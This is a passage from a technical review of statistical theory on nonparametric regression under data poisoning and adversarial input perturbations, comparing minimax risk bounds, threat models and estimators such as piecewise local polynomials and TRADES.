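The proof that this works relies on the attacker being able to disturb only an area of order Tm/n. If the projected curve is wrong by a at its worst point, the error can't drop to zero immediately, because both functions are Lipschitz. The error must fill a cone with height a and radius proportional to a, which has volume of order a^(d+1), so a is at most of order (Tm/n)^(1/(d+1)). The integral of the squared error is at most the area times the peak error, so it is at most of order (Tm/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)).

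In simulations with 10,000 samples and up to 5,000 false outputs, Zhao and Wan tried three attacks. The first changed randomly chosen outputs to 10 or −10, the second changed all the chosen outputs to 10, and the third concentrated the false values around two random points. The plain local average and median-of-means failed under every attack. The trimmed mean worked when there were few false outputs and they were scattered, and the Huber estimator could handle more of them, but both failed under the concentrated attack. The projected estimator did well against all three.

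The projection requires a value for L. It runs over a grid, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the dimension d. Zhao and Wan used 50 grid points for d = 1 and a 20 by 20 grid for d = 2. At 20 points per coordinate, ten dimensions would require about 10^13 grid points. Zhao and Wan describe the method as designed mainly for low dimensions.

### How much harm no method can prevent

For Lipschitz functions, Zhao and Wan prove that the poisoning risk of the best possible estimator is at least of order

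(m/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)) + n^(−2/(d+2)).

The second term is the minimax rate without an attacker. The first comes from a bump that the attacker can hide.

Suppose f* is either zero everywhere or zero except for one cone-shaped bump of height h and radius h, which is about as steep as a Lipschitz constant of 1 permits. If the attacker can make both cases produce samples with the same distribution, no method can tell them apart, so every method has substantial error in at least one of them.

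The ball under the bump holds about nh^d training inputs, but the attacker doesn't have to alter all of their outputs. Where the bump has height g, it shifts the distribution of the output by g, and with normal noise of standard deviation σ the shifted and unshifted distributions coincide except for a share of at most g/(2σ). The attacker needs to alter only that share. Since g is of order h, the total is of order

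m ≈ nh^d · h = nh^(d+1), so that h ≈ (m/n)^(1/(d+1)).

The squared error is of order h² over a region of volume h^d, and h^(d+2) = (m/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)).

For example, if d = 1, n = 10,000, σ = 1 and the bump has height and radius 0.2, about 4,000 inputs lie under it. The attacker has to alter at most about 200 of their outputs on average, so a budget of 400 is more than enough. Every estimator then has an average squared error of at least 0.0013 in one of the two cases. The attacker draws the false outputs from values that ordinary noise could easily have produced, so discarding outliers does not defend against this attack.

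The upper bound on the projected Huber estimator's error has an attack term of (m ln n/n)^((d+2)/(d+1)), plus the usual terms for mismatch and noise. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for every m, up to powers of ln n. For d = 1, the attack term exceeds the ordinary error once m is larger than about n^(5/9), or roughly 170 out of 10,000 samples if constants are ignored.

The same bump settles the question about the supremum. Suppose the cube is divided into cells of width 2h, and f* has a bump in each cell independently with probability 1/2. An attacker who could choose a new alteration for each X would need to hide only the bump in X's cell, which takes the same budget of about nh^(d+1). The squared error would then be of order h² at every input, and the risk would be at least of order (m/n)^(2/(d+1)). For d = 1 and m/n = 0.01, that is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the rate that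 Zhao and Wan prove. Their upper bound would therefore be false for the definition as printed, but it holds for P_m.

Peng and Yang point out that these results and proof techniques may not apply to future X-attacks. The bump argument works by making two samples look alike, but a future X-attacker never changes the sample.

### Smoother functions and bounded outputs

*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) studies a related problem with one input coordinate. In its formal model, the inputs are fixed and the attacker changes only the outputs. The abstract describes an adversary who corrupts "a subset of the input data", where "input data" means the data that go into the learning method. The supremum over attacks is taken outside the integral over x, as in P_m.

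The model also requires false outputs to lie between −M and M, the range of f*, on the grounds that a learner would easily spot anything more extreme. It further requires f* to have a square-integrable second derivative (membership in the second-order Sobolev space), which makes it smoother than a Lipschitz function.

The estimator is the cubic smoothing spline, a standard tool that predates this literature by decades. It is the function g that minimises

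(1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² + λ ∫ g″(x)² dx.

The first term rewards closeness to the data, the second penalises bending, and λ sets the balance between them. A larger λ plays the part of a wider window. Moradi and colleagues bound the poisoning risk of the spline by a constant times

λ ∫ f*″(x)² dx + σ²/(nλ^(1/4)) + m²(M² + σ²)/(n²λ^(1/2)).

Without an attacker, λ = n^(−4/5) balances the first two terms and gives the minimax rate n^(−4/5). The third term stays below this as long as m is at most about n^0.4, or 40 samples out of 10,000, so the spline remains rate-optimal with the same λ. For larger m the learner has to smooth more, and λ = (m/n)^(4/3) gives a risk of order (m/n)^(4/3), which tends to zero whenever the altered share m/n does. In simulations with f*(x) = x sin(x), both scattered and concentrated attacks produced errors that fell with n about as fast as these bounds predict.

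Much of the robustness comes from the cap on false outputs. A smoothing spline, like a local average, is a weighted sum of the outputs, so without the cap a single false output could move it any distance. With the cap, a plain local average of 20 outputs also moves by at most a tenth of M per false output. The contrast that Moradi and colleagues draw with the fragile local average in Zhao and Wan is therefore partly due to different assumptions about the attacker.

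In the other direction, they prove that no estimator can have a worst-case risk below the order of

(m/n)³ + n^(−4/5).

The attack term again comes from a hidden bump, now of height and width m/n, and the attacker can alter the roughly m outputs under it. The bump's height squared times its width gives (m/n)³. If m is a constant fraction of n, the bump stays the same size as n grows, and no estimator can make the error vanish. The spline therefore tolerates false outputs as long as their share of the sample goes to zero, and no method can tolerate more.

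For shares between these extremes, (m/n)³ is a very weak lower bound, and a better bump raises it. The bump in the proof has to flatten out from a slope of −1 within a distance of (m/n)², so the integral of its squared second derivative grows without limit as m/n shrinks. The spline's upper bound contains that integral and is uniform only over functions for which the integral stays below a fixed value. With the integral limited this way, a bump of width w can be about w^(3/2) high. By Zhao and Wan's count, hiding it takes about n · w · w^(3/2) false outputs. Setting this equal to m gives w = (m/n)^(2/5) and a squared error of order (m/n)^(8/5).

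Ignoring constants, when m/n = 0.01, the cube of m/n is 0.000001, the improved floor is about 0.0006 and the spline's guarantee is about 0.002. So the spline is much closer to optimal than the published bounds suggest. The improved floor also implies that no estimator can keep the clean-data rate once m grows faster than √n. The spline's guarantee may be pessimistic, because the proof treats every input as if it suffered the largest deviation the attacker causes anywhere on the interval.

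### When the training inputs are false too

Someone who enters invented sales into the website's records makes up the floor areas as well as the prices. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Li and Neykov, 2026) allows for this with an attacker who inspects the whole clean sample and then replaces up to m complete input-output pairs with any values. The error is still the average squared difference between the estimate and f* at clean inputs.

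If the noise in the unaltered data has bounded variance but may be heavy-tailed, the best achievable risk is, up to constant factors, the larger of the clean-data rate and m/n. This holds for a wide range of function classes. For Hölder functions, the clean-data rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

An example shows where the term m/n comes from. Suppose one honest output in 100 is 10 units too high, and the rest are slightly too low, so that the noise averages zero. The rare values give the noise a variance of about 1 and contribute 10/100 = 0.1 to the average. An attacker who may alter 1% of the sample can overwrite them all, which lowers the apparent average by 0.1 and causes a squared error of 0.01, equal to m/n. The learner can't detect this, because a sample without such values could just as well be honest.

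Li and Neykov's lower bound uses an attack that changes only outputs, and their upper bound holds even if the attacker also changes inputs. So under heavy-tailed noise, being able to falsify inputs doesn't change the rate. Local methods give some intuition for this. In a window with 20 honest sales, a poisoner can make most of the prices false by changing 11 of them. Moving in false sales from elsewhere would take 21, because the 20 honest sales remain.

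For m/n = 0.01 and d = 1, the rate m/n is ten times Zhao and Wan's 0.001 because the noise is heavier. Li and Neykov also have a sharper theorem for light-tailed noise, with an attack term of (m/n)² up to a squared logarithm. It requires that no two functions in the class differ only on a very small region. Linear functions of normally distributed inputs satisfy this condition, but two Lipschitz functions can differ by just a narrow bump, which violates it. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Zhao and Wan's larger lower bound for Lipschitz functions, and it leaves open whether false inputs would help an attacker against those functions under light-tailed noise.

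In linear regression, keeping the inputs clean can reduce the error that contamination causes. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers d normally distributed inputs and n samples, a share ε of which are contaminated. If the contamination affects both inputs and outputs, the best possible error in the coefficients is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). For a constant ε, this error doesn't vanish however much data is collected. If each output has an independent chance ε of contamination and the inputs stay clean, the second term falls to ε/√(log(nε²/d + e)).

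The improvement comes from inputs far from zero. An error of 0.1 in a slope shifts the prediction by 0.1 at X = 1 and by 0.3 at X = 3, so a false output of a given size distorts the slope less when its input is larger in magnitude. With one input coordinate, the learner can discard all samples with small |X| and fit a line to the rest by minimising absolute errors. This is safe only if the remaining inputs are genuine, because an attacker who could invent inputs would choose ones far from zero.

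The gain comes slowly as n grows. With ε = 0.1 and d = 1, the contamination term falls from 0.1σ to about 0.046σ at n = 10,000 and about 0.021σ at n = 10^12. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give formal evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve this gain in high dimensions. The gain depends on the falsified outputs being chosen at random. If the attacker can choose them, as in Zhao and Wan and in Moradi and colleagues, the best achievable error is again of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), even though every input is clean.

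## How does a future X-attack differ from other threats at test time?

Several other threats are more like a future X-attack than data poisoning is, because they also arise after the model is fitted and leave the training data clean. Papers on adversarial robustness often evaluate models under one of these threats instead of measuring the adversarial L2 risk, and the results can differ greatly even for a model with no estimation error.

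The straight line f*(x) = 2x, with a standard normal input X, shows how large the differences are. Suppose the learner has found the line exactly, so f̂ = f*. The radius is r = 0.1, and the noise ξ is normal with variance σ² = 1. The noise adds σ² = 1 to any squared error against Y, so the table subtracts it wherever Y appears.

| Threat | Risk | What the attacker knows | Value for f̂ = f* |
|---|---|---|---|
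| Future X-attack | E sup [f̂(X′) − f*(X)]² | f̂, f* and X | 0.04 |
| Attacker sees Y first | E sup [f̂(X′) − Y]² − σ² | f̂, X and Y | 0.36 |
| Correct answer moves with the input | E sup [f̂(X′) − f*(X′)]² | f̂, f* and X | 0 |
| Whole distribution shifts | sup E_Q[f̂(X′) − Y]² − σ², over distributions Q near the original | f̂ and the joint distribution of X and Y | 0.36 or 0.44, depending on the distance between distributions |
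| Random disturbance U | E[f̂(X + U) − f*(X)]² | Nothing | 0.013, for U uniform between −r and r |

### When the attacker sees the output first

Most work on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker knows an image's true label before changing it. Peng and Yang call such attacks output-aware. On the website with the flats, an output-aware attacker might know a flat's sale price from the signed contract. If the flat sold for more than the average for its size, the attacker can enter a smaller area and push the estimate further below that price.

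Without knowing Y, the attacker can move the true line's output by 0.2 and cause a squared error of 0.04 against f*(X). An attacker who knows Y sees that the prediction already misses it by |ξ|, and adds 0.2 to the miss:

E(|ξ| + 0.2)² = 1 + 0.4 · E|ξ| + 0.04 ≈ 1.36,

because E|ξ| is about 0.798. The excess over the noise is 0.36, nine times the adversarial L2 risk. The gap widens as r shrinks, because the gain from knowing the noise is proportional to r and the rest to r². At r = 0.01, the excess is 0.032 with Y and 0.0004 without it.

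The best estimator also depends on the threat. The true slope minimises the adversarial L2 risk up to a radius of about 0.80, but it is not the best choice against an output-aware attacker, however small the radius. At r = 0.1, the best slope against this attacker is about 1.91. Using it instead of the true slope lowers the excess from 0.359 to 0.351 but raises the adversarial L2 risk from 0.04 to 0.07.

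Convergence does carry over. An output-aware attacker can always ignore Y, so the excess is at least R_r. In the other direction, the largest error against Y is at most |ξ| plus the largest error against f*(X). Squaring this and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product gives

R_r ≤ excess ≤ R_r + 2σ√R_r.

Peng and Yang prove a similar bound for absolute errors and, up to constants, for higher powers. If R_r tends to zero, the output-aware excess does too, but possibly much more slowly. For example, when σ = 1, an R_r of 0.0001 still allows an excess of 0.02. When the input almost determines the output, as with a clear photograph of a traffic sign, σ is close to zero and knowing Y hardly helps the attacker.

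### When the correct answer moves with the input

The adversarial L2 risk compares the estimator's output at the perturbed input X′ with a fixed target, f*(X). If the target instead moves with the input, the output at X′ counts as wrong only if it differs from f*(X′). In regression, this gives the localized sup-norm risk, which is the expected largest squared difference between f̂(X′) and f*(X′) over points X′ near X.

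The risk can be larger under either the fixed target or the moving one. At r = 0.1, a fitted slope of 2.1 has a risk of 0.088 under the fixed target and 0.012 under the moving one. An estimator that always predicts zero has a risk of 4 under the fixed target and 4.68 under the moving one, because the attacker can move X to where f* is further from zero.

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018, mainly in work on classification, about which target to compare a model's output at x′ with. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) list three options: the model's output at x, the true label of x and the true label of x′. They argue for the true label of x′, because only a mismatch with that label guarantees that the model has misclassified the input it received.

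The test case is a rule that returns 1 only if every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 4 bits, the learned list has those 4 plus 96 more, and the inputs are random bits. The learned rule almost always returns 0. An attacker can switch on whichever of the 4 true bits are off, two on average, which makes the correct answer 1 while the learned rule still returns 0. If the target is instead fixed at the original label, the attacker must make the learned rule return 1 on an input labeled 0. This takes about 47 changes on average, counting zero for inputs that the rule already misclassifies. The fixed target therefore makes the rule look very robust, although two changes are usually enough to produce an input it gets wrong.

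In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) also prefer the moving target, because even the true function can have a high risk under the fixed one. Their example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of these bits changes the correct answer, so the true function has a fixed-target risk of 1.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) draws a different conclusion from a similar example, in which labels alternate along a line in strips as wide as the attack radius. The best classifier for clean inputs makes no errors without an attack but errs on every input under attack. A classifier that always returns the same label errs half the time in both cases. Zhang and colleagues keep the fixed target and treat this as a trade-off between accuracy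 and robustness.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, reply that the trade-off may come from the definition, because the fixed target favours models that vary less than the truth. They trained a network to minimise the fixed-target risk in a toy problem with one input coordinate, and tracked both risks. Both fell until the fixed-target risk reached about 0.12, which is how much the truth varies within the neighbourhood. After that, the fixed-target risk kept falling while the moving-target risk rose. The effect is strongest for very large attacks. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that once the attacker can reach every input, the best predictor is a constant under the fixed target and the true function under the moving one.

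The moving target has two drawbacks of its own. Evaluating it requires the true answer at x′, where there is usually no label, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the fixed target for this reason. It can also count errors at points where no data exist. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, two bits are always equal in the data and the label is a copy of one of them, but the learner cannot tell which one from any sample. An attacker who flips one bit makes the two disagree, so every learning method has a moving-target risk of at least 1/2 under at least one of the two possible truths. The usual regression assumption that the inputs have positive density over the whole cube rules this case out.

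The fixed target suits shifts that leave the object unchanged, such as a mistyped floor area or fog in front of a traffic sign. A moving target would suit the website if it bought flats at its own estimates. Someone who owns several flats of 65 to 75 square metres would offer the one that the site overvalues most. The stated area of that flat is correct, and the site's expected overpayment is f̂(x′) − f*(x′).

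By the triangle inequality, the square roots of the fixed-target and moving-target risks differ by at most √C_r, where C_r = E sup [f*(X′) − f*(X)]² is the fixed-target risk of the true function f*. Pang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for distances between predicted and true label distributions. If f* changes by at most L times the distance moved, √C_r is at most Lr, so convergence under either target implies convergence under the other when r shrinks to zero. With a constant radius, the moving-target risk can vanish with more data, but the fixed-target risk stays positive unless f* is constant.

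### When the whole distribution shifts

Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the original one. The neighbourhood is usually defined by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The order-2 distance uses the root-mean-square distance moved, and the order-∞ distance uses the largest. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) explains informally that a distribution is within order-∞ distance r of the original if moving each point by at most r can produce it.

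Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that for discrete labels, an attacker who sees the label and moves each input by at most r can cause exactly as much expected loss as one who shifts the input distribution of each class by at most r in Wasserstein distance of order ∞. The first attacker can do no more damage than the second, because moving the inputs produces a permitted shifted distribution. Conversely, any permitted shifted distribution has a matching between old and new points that are at most r apart, and an attacker can use this matching to move the inputs one by one. Placing the supremum over distributions outside the expectation does not weaken the attacker, because a shifted distribution can move different inputs in different directions.

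*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) states the same correspondence for a setting that includes regression. It uses a distance that is infinite between points with different Y values, so the attacker can move only X. The size and direction of the shift may still depend on Y, so the excess for the true line is 0.36, as for an output-aware attack, rather than 0.04.

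Order 2 gives the attacker more freedom, because only the root-mean-square shift has to stay within r. For a line with slope b̂, Mehrabi and colleagues derive the loss

(√E(Y − b̂X)² + r|b̂|)².

For the true line, this is (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44, an excess of 0.44. The attacker achieves it by shifting each input by r|ξ|, which uses most of the budget on inputs that the model already predicts badly. Each error then grows from |ξ| to 1.2|ξ|.

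For less regular estimators the difference can be very large. Suppose three input coordinates are spread evenly over the unit cube, f* is constant, and f̂ is exact except at the centre, where it is 100 units too high. With r = 0.01, a future X-attacker can exploit only inputs within 0.01 of the centre, and the adversarial L2 risk is about 0.04. An order-2 attacker can leave most inputs alone and move all those within about 0.13 of the centre, almost 1% of the total, onto the centre, which makes the excess about 96. A small adversarial L2 risk therefore does not guarantee a small excess under order-2 shifts. The reverse guarantee holds, because an order-2 attacker is at least as strong as an output-aware one with the same r, as Pydi and Jog prove for discrete labels.

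According to Peng and Yang, Matthew Staib and Stefanie Jegelka showed in 2017 that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation with a Wasserstein neighbourhood. Later researchers used the connection to derive upper bounds on the risk of adversarially trained models. Without matching lower bounds, these results don't determine a minimax rate.

"Distribution shift" often has another meaning: the inputs change but the distribution of Y at each input does not. For example, more large flats may come on the market while the average price for each size stays the same. The target then moves with the input, so f* has no excess loss under any shift. Peng and Yang define the distributional loss this way, but add that a suitable Wasserstein neighbourhood makes it at least as large as the output-aware loss. That can't be true of the definition as printed, because for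 the true line the distributional loss would be 1 for every neighbourhood, while the output-aware loss is 1.36. The theorems behind the statement require each input to keep its original Y when it moves.

### When nobody aims the disturbance

A surveyor's measurement error or the blur in a photograph also changes the input, but neither is chosen to exploit f̂'s weaknesses. If U is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the true line's expected squared error is 4 · 0.01/3 ≈ 0.013, a third of the worst case.

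The gap between random and worst-case shifts grows with the number of inputs. If the learner knows a linear function of d inputs exactly, a shift of Euclidean length r in a random direction causes on average 1/d of the squared error that the worst shift of that length causes. With 1,000 inputs, an attacker who picks the worst direction causes a thousand times the average squared error of a random shift.

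Robustness to random disturbances is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a network's training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network classified 94.64% of clean images correctly. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, its accuracy fell to 0.15%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

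A bound on R_r also covers random disturbances of length at most r, but the best estimator is different. If the random disturbance U has variance τ² and is independent of X, the best slope is 2/(1 + τ²), or about 1.993 for the uniform disturbance above. This is slightly flatter than the true slope, which minimises the worst-case risk at small radii. In the worst case, the product of slope error and shift raises the risk of a flatter line, but this product averages to zero when the shift is random.

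Minimax results exist for random shifts too. Peng and Yang cite a 2021 paper in which Xing and others found the best possible rate for nonparametric classification when the test input moves to a random point on a sphere around it. A nearest-neighbour rule achieves this rate.

### The TRADES objective

All the measures above that involve f* share a practical problem: the learner doesn't know f*. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training objective, TRADES, that avoids it by penalising inaccuracy and instability separately. For a classifier with score f(X) and label Y = ±1, the objective is

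E[φ(f(X)Y) + max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ)],

where the maximum runs over all X′ within distance r of X, and φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises scores that change sign when the input shifts, and λ sets the balance between the two.

For regression with squared loss and equal weights, Peng and Yang write the objective as

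T(f̂) = E[(f̂(X) − Y)² + sup (f̂(X′) − f̂(X))²].

The first term equals the standard L2 risk plus the noise variance. Call the standard risk S, and let V be the expected value of the supremum. The TRADES excess is then T(f̂) − σ² = S + V, and Peng and Yang prove that

(S + V)/5 ≤ R_r(f̂, f*) ≤ 2(S + V).

For the upper bound, split the error at the unshifted input:

|f̂(X′) − f*(X)| ≤ |f̂(X′) − f̂(X)| + |f̂(X) − f*(X)|.

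Since (a + b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², squaring and averaging gives R_r ≤ 2V + 2S.

The lower bound combines two inequalities. First, the attacker may leave X unchanged, so R_r ≥ S. Second, by the midpoint-and-range identity, the worst error is at least half the range of f̂ over the ball. The difference between f̂(X′) and f̂(X) can't exceed that range, so R_r ≥ V/4, or 4R_r ≥ V. Adding this to R_r ≥ S gives 5R_r ≥ S + V.

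No better constants exist. Let f* = 0, and let f̂ = 1 except at isolated points, with at least one such point within r of every input. If f̂ is 2 at those points, then S = 1, V = 1 and R_r = 4, which is twice the TRADES excess S + V. If f̂ is −1 at those points instead, then S = 1, V = 4 and R_r = 1, which is one fifth of the excess.

The inequality is useful because an operator can estimate T from clean data. Estimating the first term requires only ordinary pairs of inputs and outputs. Estimating the second requires no outputs, so unlabelled inputs help. Computing bounds on R_r from T also requires an estimate of the noise variance σ², which is the same for every f̂.

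Because neither constant depends on n, the TRADES excess tends to zero exactly when R_r does, and at the same rate. A minimax rate for one is therefore a minimax rate for the other. Pang and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for losses that satisfy the triangle inequality.

Individual estimators can rank differently under the TRADES excess and the adversarial L2 risk, because the bounds differ by a factor of ten. For the straight line with r = 0.5, a slope of 2/(1 + r²) = 1.6 minimises the TRADES excess, but its adversarial L2 risk is about 1.31, compared with 1 for the true slope.

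## How small can the risk be made under a future X-attack?

Two obstacles keep the adversarial L2 risk above zero. The noise limits what anyone can learn about f* from n samples, and the attacker can exploit the slopes of f* even if the learner knows f* perfectly. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang proved how the two combine. Over a Hölder class with smoothness β, the highest risk of the best possible estimator is of order

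r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The term with n is the ordinary minimax rate, which comes from estimation error alone. The term with r is the risk added by the attacker. For β = 1, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the estimation term is about 0.0022. A shift of r = 0.01 adds 0.0001, which is negligible in comparison, but a shift of r = 0.1 adds 0.01, which dominates the risk.

The theorem assumes sub-Gaussian noise and inputs whose density on the cube lies between two positive constants. f* and its derivatives up to order k must also be bounded. The hidden constants depend on β, d, L and the noise level, but not on n or r. The upper bound holds for any perturbation sets that contain x and stay within distance r of it. The lower bound requires the shared direction of attack described earlier, which every p-norm ball provides. Since d is fixed, the choice of norm affects only the constants. If the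 error is raised to a power q instead of 2, both exponents change in proportion to q.

### The critical radius

The attack begins to matter at the radius where the two terms are equal. For β up to 1, setting r^(2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) gives a critical radius of n^(−1/(2β+d)). For β above 1, setting r² = n^(−2β/(2β+d)) gives a critical radius of n^(−β/(2β+d)). One passage in the 2026 paper on interpolation has the exponent as −min(1, β)/(2β+d), which is correct only at β = 1. A later passage has the correct exponent.

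The table gives orders of magnitude for d = 1 and n = 10,000.

| Smoothness β | Estimation term | Critical radius | Attack term at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.0022 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00063 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00028 | 0.017 | 0.01 |

The critical radius rises with β until β = 1 and then falls. Up to β = 1, a smoother f* changes less over a short distance, which weakens the attacker. Beyond that, extra smoothness still helps the learner estimate f* but no longer weakens the attacker, because even a straight line, which is as smooth as a function can be, changes in proportion to r.

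More data lowers the critical radius too. At β = 1 and d = 1, it falls from 0.046 to 0.01 as n grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000. If the attack radius is fixed at 0.1, the estimation term falls to the level of the attack term at about n = 1,000, and more data beyond that can't lower the order of the risk.

In ten dimensions, with β = 1 and n = 10,000, the critical radius is about 0.46. The radius is this large only because the estimation term is already 0.22, so its size isn't very reassuring.

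### Splitting the error

The upper bound uses the triangle inequality that links the fixed-target and moving-target risks. Squaring it gives

R_r ≤ 2E sup [f̂(X′) − f*(X′)]² + 2E sup [f*(X′) − f*(X)]².

The second expectation measures how much f* varies within the ball, and it does not depend on the estimator. The attack term comes from bounding this expectation. For β up to 1, the Hölder condition gives a bound of L²r^(2β). For larger β, the slope of f* is bounded, so the expectation is at most a constant times r².

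The first expectation is the localized sup-norm risk. To keep it small, the learner needs an estimator whose worst error in a neighbourhood is of the same order as its error at a typical point. An estimator can have a small standard risk without this property, and the spiked estimators are an example. Estimators that fit every noisy output exactly don't have it either.

An estimator with the optimal largest error over the whole cube has squared error of order (ln n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)), which is worse than the best possible rate by only a logarithmic factor. Peng and Yang avoid that loss by controlling the error only within the attacker's reach.

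### The piecewise local polynomial estimator

Their estimator has a bandwidth h, like the local average, and works in four steps.

1. Divide the cube into equal cells, with M cells along each side and M of order 1/h.
2. Around the centre of each cell, take the training points within distance h and fit a polynomial to them by weighted least squares. Its degree must be at least k, the largest integer strictly below β.
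3. If the points in a window barely determine the polynomial, stabilise the fit by adding a small constant τ to the diagonal of the least-squares matrix. If the window is empty, use zero.
4. When an input arrives, find its cell and evaluate that cell's polynomial there.

For β up to 1, a polynomial of degree zero is enough, and the estimator is a step function. The website would quote one average price for all flats between, say, 68 and 72 square metres, and another for the next range.

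An ordinary local polynomial estimator instead fits a new polynomial at every input. An attacker with a whole ball to search could then choose among infinitely many fits. With the piecewise version, a ball of radius r touches at most (2rM + 2)^d cells, so only that many polynomials can go wrong. The noise contributes an error of variance about 1/(nh^d) to each. The expected largest of K such squared errors grows only like ln K, which limits the localized sup-norm risk, up to constants, to

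h^(2β) + ln(2 + r/h)/(nh^d).

The term h^(2β) is the mismatch between f* and the best polynomial in each window.

The stabilisation in step 3 deals with unlucky samples. If a window contains only a few badly placed points, an unrestricted polynomial can take enormous values. R_r averages over samples, so even one such value in a rare sample could make it large. With τ, the values grow at most polynomially in n, while the probability of such a sample falls exponentially in nh^d.

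Peng and Yang choose h of order max(r, n^(−1/(2β+d))). With h at least of order r, the ball touches a bounded number of cells, so letting the attacker choose among them increases the risk by only a constant factor. If r is below the ordinary bandwidth n^(−1/(2β+d)), the localized risk is of the ordinary minimax order. If r is above it, setting h = r gives r^(2β) + 1/(nr^d), where the noise term 1/(nr^d) is the smaller. Adding the variation of f* gives the minimax rate in both cases.

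Windows that are far too narrow raise the risk more under an attack than without one. For example, with n = 10,000, d = 1, noise variance 1, r = 0.1 and h = 0.001, each window holds about 20 points, so the noise contributes 0.05 to the squared error at a typical input. But the attacker can choose among about 200 cells, and the largest squared noise error among them averages around 0.4.

Choosing h as large as r is sufficient for the proof, but h can be smaller because the noise term in the bound grows only logarithmically with r/h. In the same example, the ordinary bandwidth of 0.046 lets a ball touch at most six cells. Since ln 6 is about 1.8, the noise term stays well below the attack term of 0.01. In general, when r exceeds the ordinary bandwidth h, the logarithm of r/h grows more slowly than any positive power of r/h, so the extra noise never exceeds the order of r^(2·min(1, β)). By the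 bound above, the ordinary bandwidth therefore achieves the minimax rate at every radius, and the adjustment that Peng and Yang recommend for strong attacks can change the constant but not the rate.

### When β and r are unknown

A learner rarely knows how smooth f* is or how far an attacker will move the inputs. For this case, Peng and Yang adapt a method that Oleg Lepski introduced in the early 1990s for choosing a bandwidth from the data.

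The learner prepares a list of candidate bandwidths, each suited to some smoothness up to a chosen maximum. The grid has about n cells per side, and at each cell the learner looks for the largest bandwidth whose fit agrees with the fits from all smaller bandwidths on the list. Two fits agree if their difference, after suitable scaling, is at most a constant times √(ln n/(nh′^d)), where h′ is the smaller bandwidth. Noise alone could explain a difference of that size.

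On the website, the learner might compare averages over windows of 10, 5 and 2 square metres. If the three averages differ only by noise, the widest window is the best choice because it uses the most sales. If the widest window's average differs from the others by more than noise, that window is probably mixing flats that are too different, and the learner tries the next widest.

The resulting risk is at most of order

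r^(2·min(1, β)) + (ln n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)).

The learner does not need to know r because the tolerance is wide enough to cover all n^d cells at once, so the error is probably within the tolerance wherever the attacker moves the input. The wider tolerance adds a logarithmic factor to the estimation term, raising it from about 0.0022 to 0.0095 for n = 10,000 and β = d = 1. At r = 0.1 this does not change the order of the risk, since the attack term is already 0.01.

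Whether the logarithm is necessary is an open question. Without an attacker, other methods adapt to unknown smoothness without increasing the standard L2 risk by a logarithmic factor. But for the risk at a single fixed point, statisticians have proved that this factor is unavoidable. The adversarial L2 risk resembles both, because it averages over inputs but takes a maximum around each one.

The method also needs a "sufficiently large" constant in the tolerance, but the theorem does not specify its value. The paper tests neither estimator on data.

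### Why no estimator can do better

The attacker may leave X unchanged, so R_r is at least the standard risk and the estimation term needs no new proof. The attack term takes more work because proofs of ordinary minimax bounds usually start from f* = 0 and add small bumps that the learner can't detect. Those functions are nearly flat, so an attacker gains little by moving the input.

Peng and Yang start from a function that varies by about r^min(1, β) within a large share of the balls. If an estimator is far from this function on average, its standard risk is large. If it is close, it must vary by a similar amount within many balls, and the attacker can turn half of that variation into error by the midpoint-and-range identity.

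The line f*(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 illustrates the dilemma. At r = 0.01, the exact line has a risk of r² = 0.0001. Rounding the line to a staircase, which is meant to keep most small shifts from changing the output, doesn't lower this risk with steps of width 0.1 or 0.01. With steps of width 0.1, most balls lie within a single step, but the rounding alone causes an average squared error of 0.1²/12, about 0.0008. With steps of width 0.01, the rounding error is negligible, but nearly every ball contains two jumps, and the risk is at least as high as the line's.

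For β up to 1, the construction is a row of waves along one coordinate. Each wave is 8r wide and has a flat bottom, a rise, a flat top and a fall, each 2r wide. For β = 0.5, a Hölder constant of 2 and r = 0.02, there are six waves, each 0.16 wide and 0.2 high. Nearly every ball of radius r overlaps a rise or a fall.

For β above 1, such waves would bend too sharply, so Peng and Yang use a single smooth ramp with flat ends. Its slope stays above a positive constant in the middle, so its variation within each ball there is proportional to r.

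The flat parts prevent an estimator from reducing its variation by cutting off the tops of the waves with little effect on its average error. That would be possible if the tops were pointed. A flat top of width 2r takes up a quarter of the wave, so an estimator that is wrong there has a higher standard risk.

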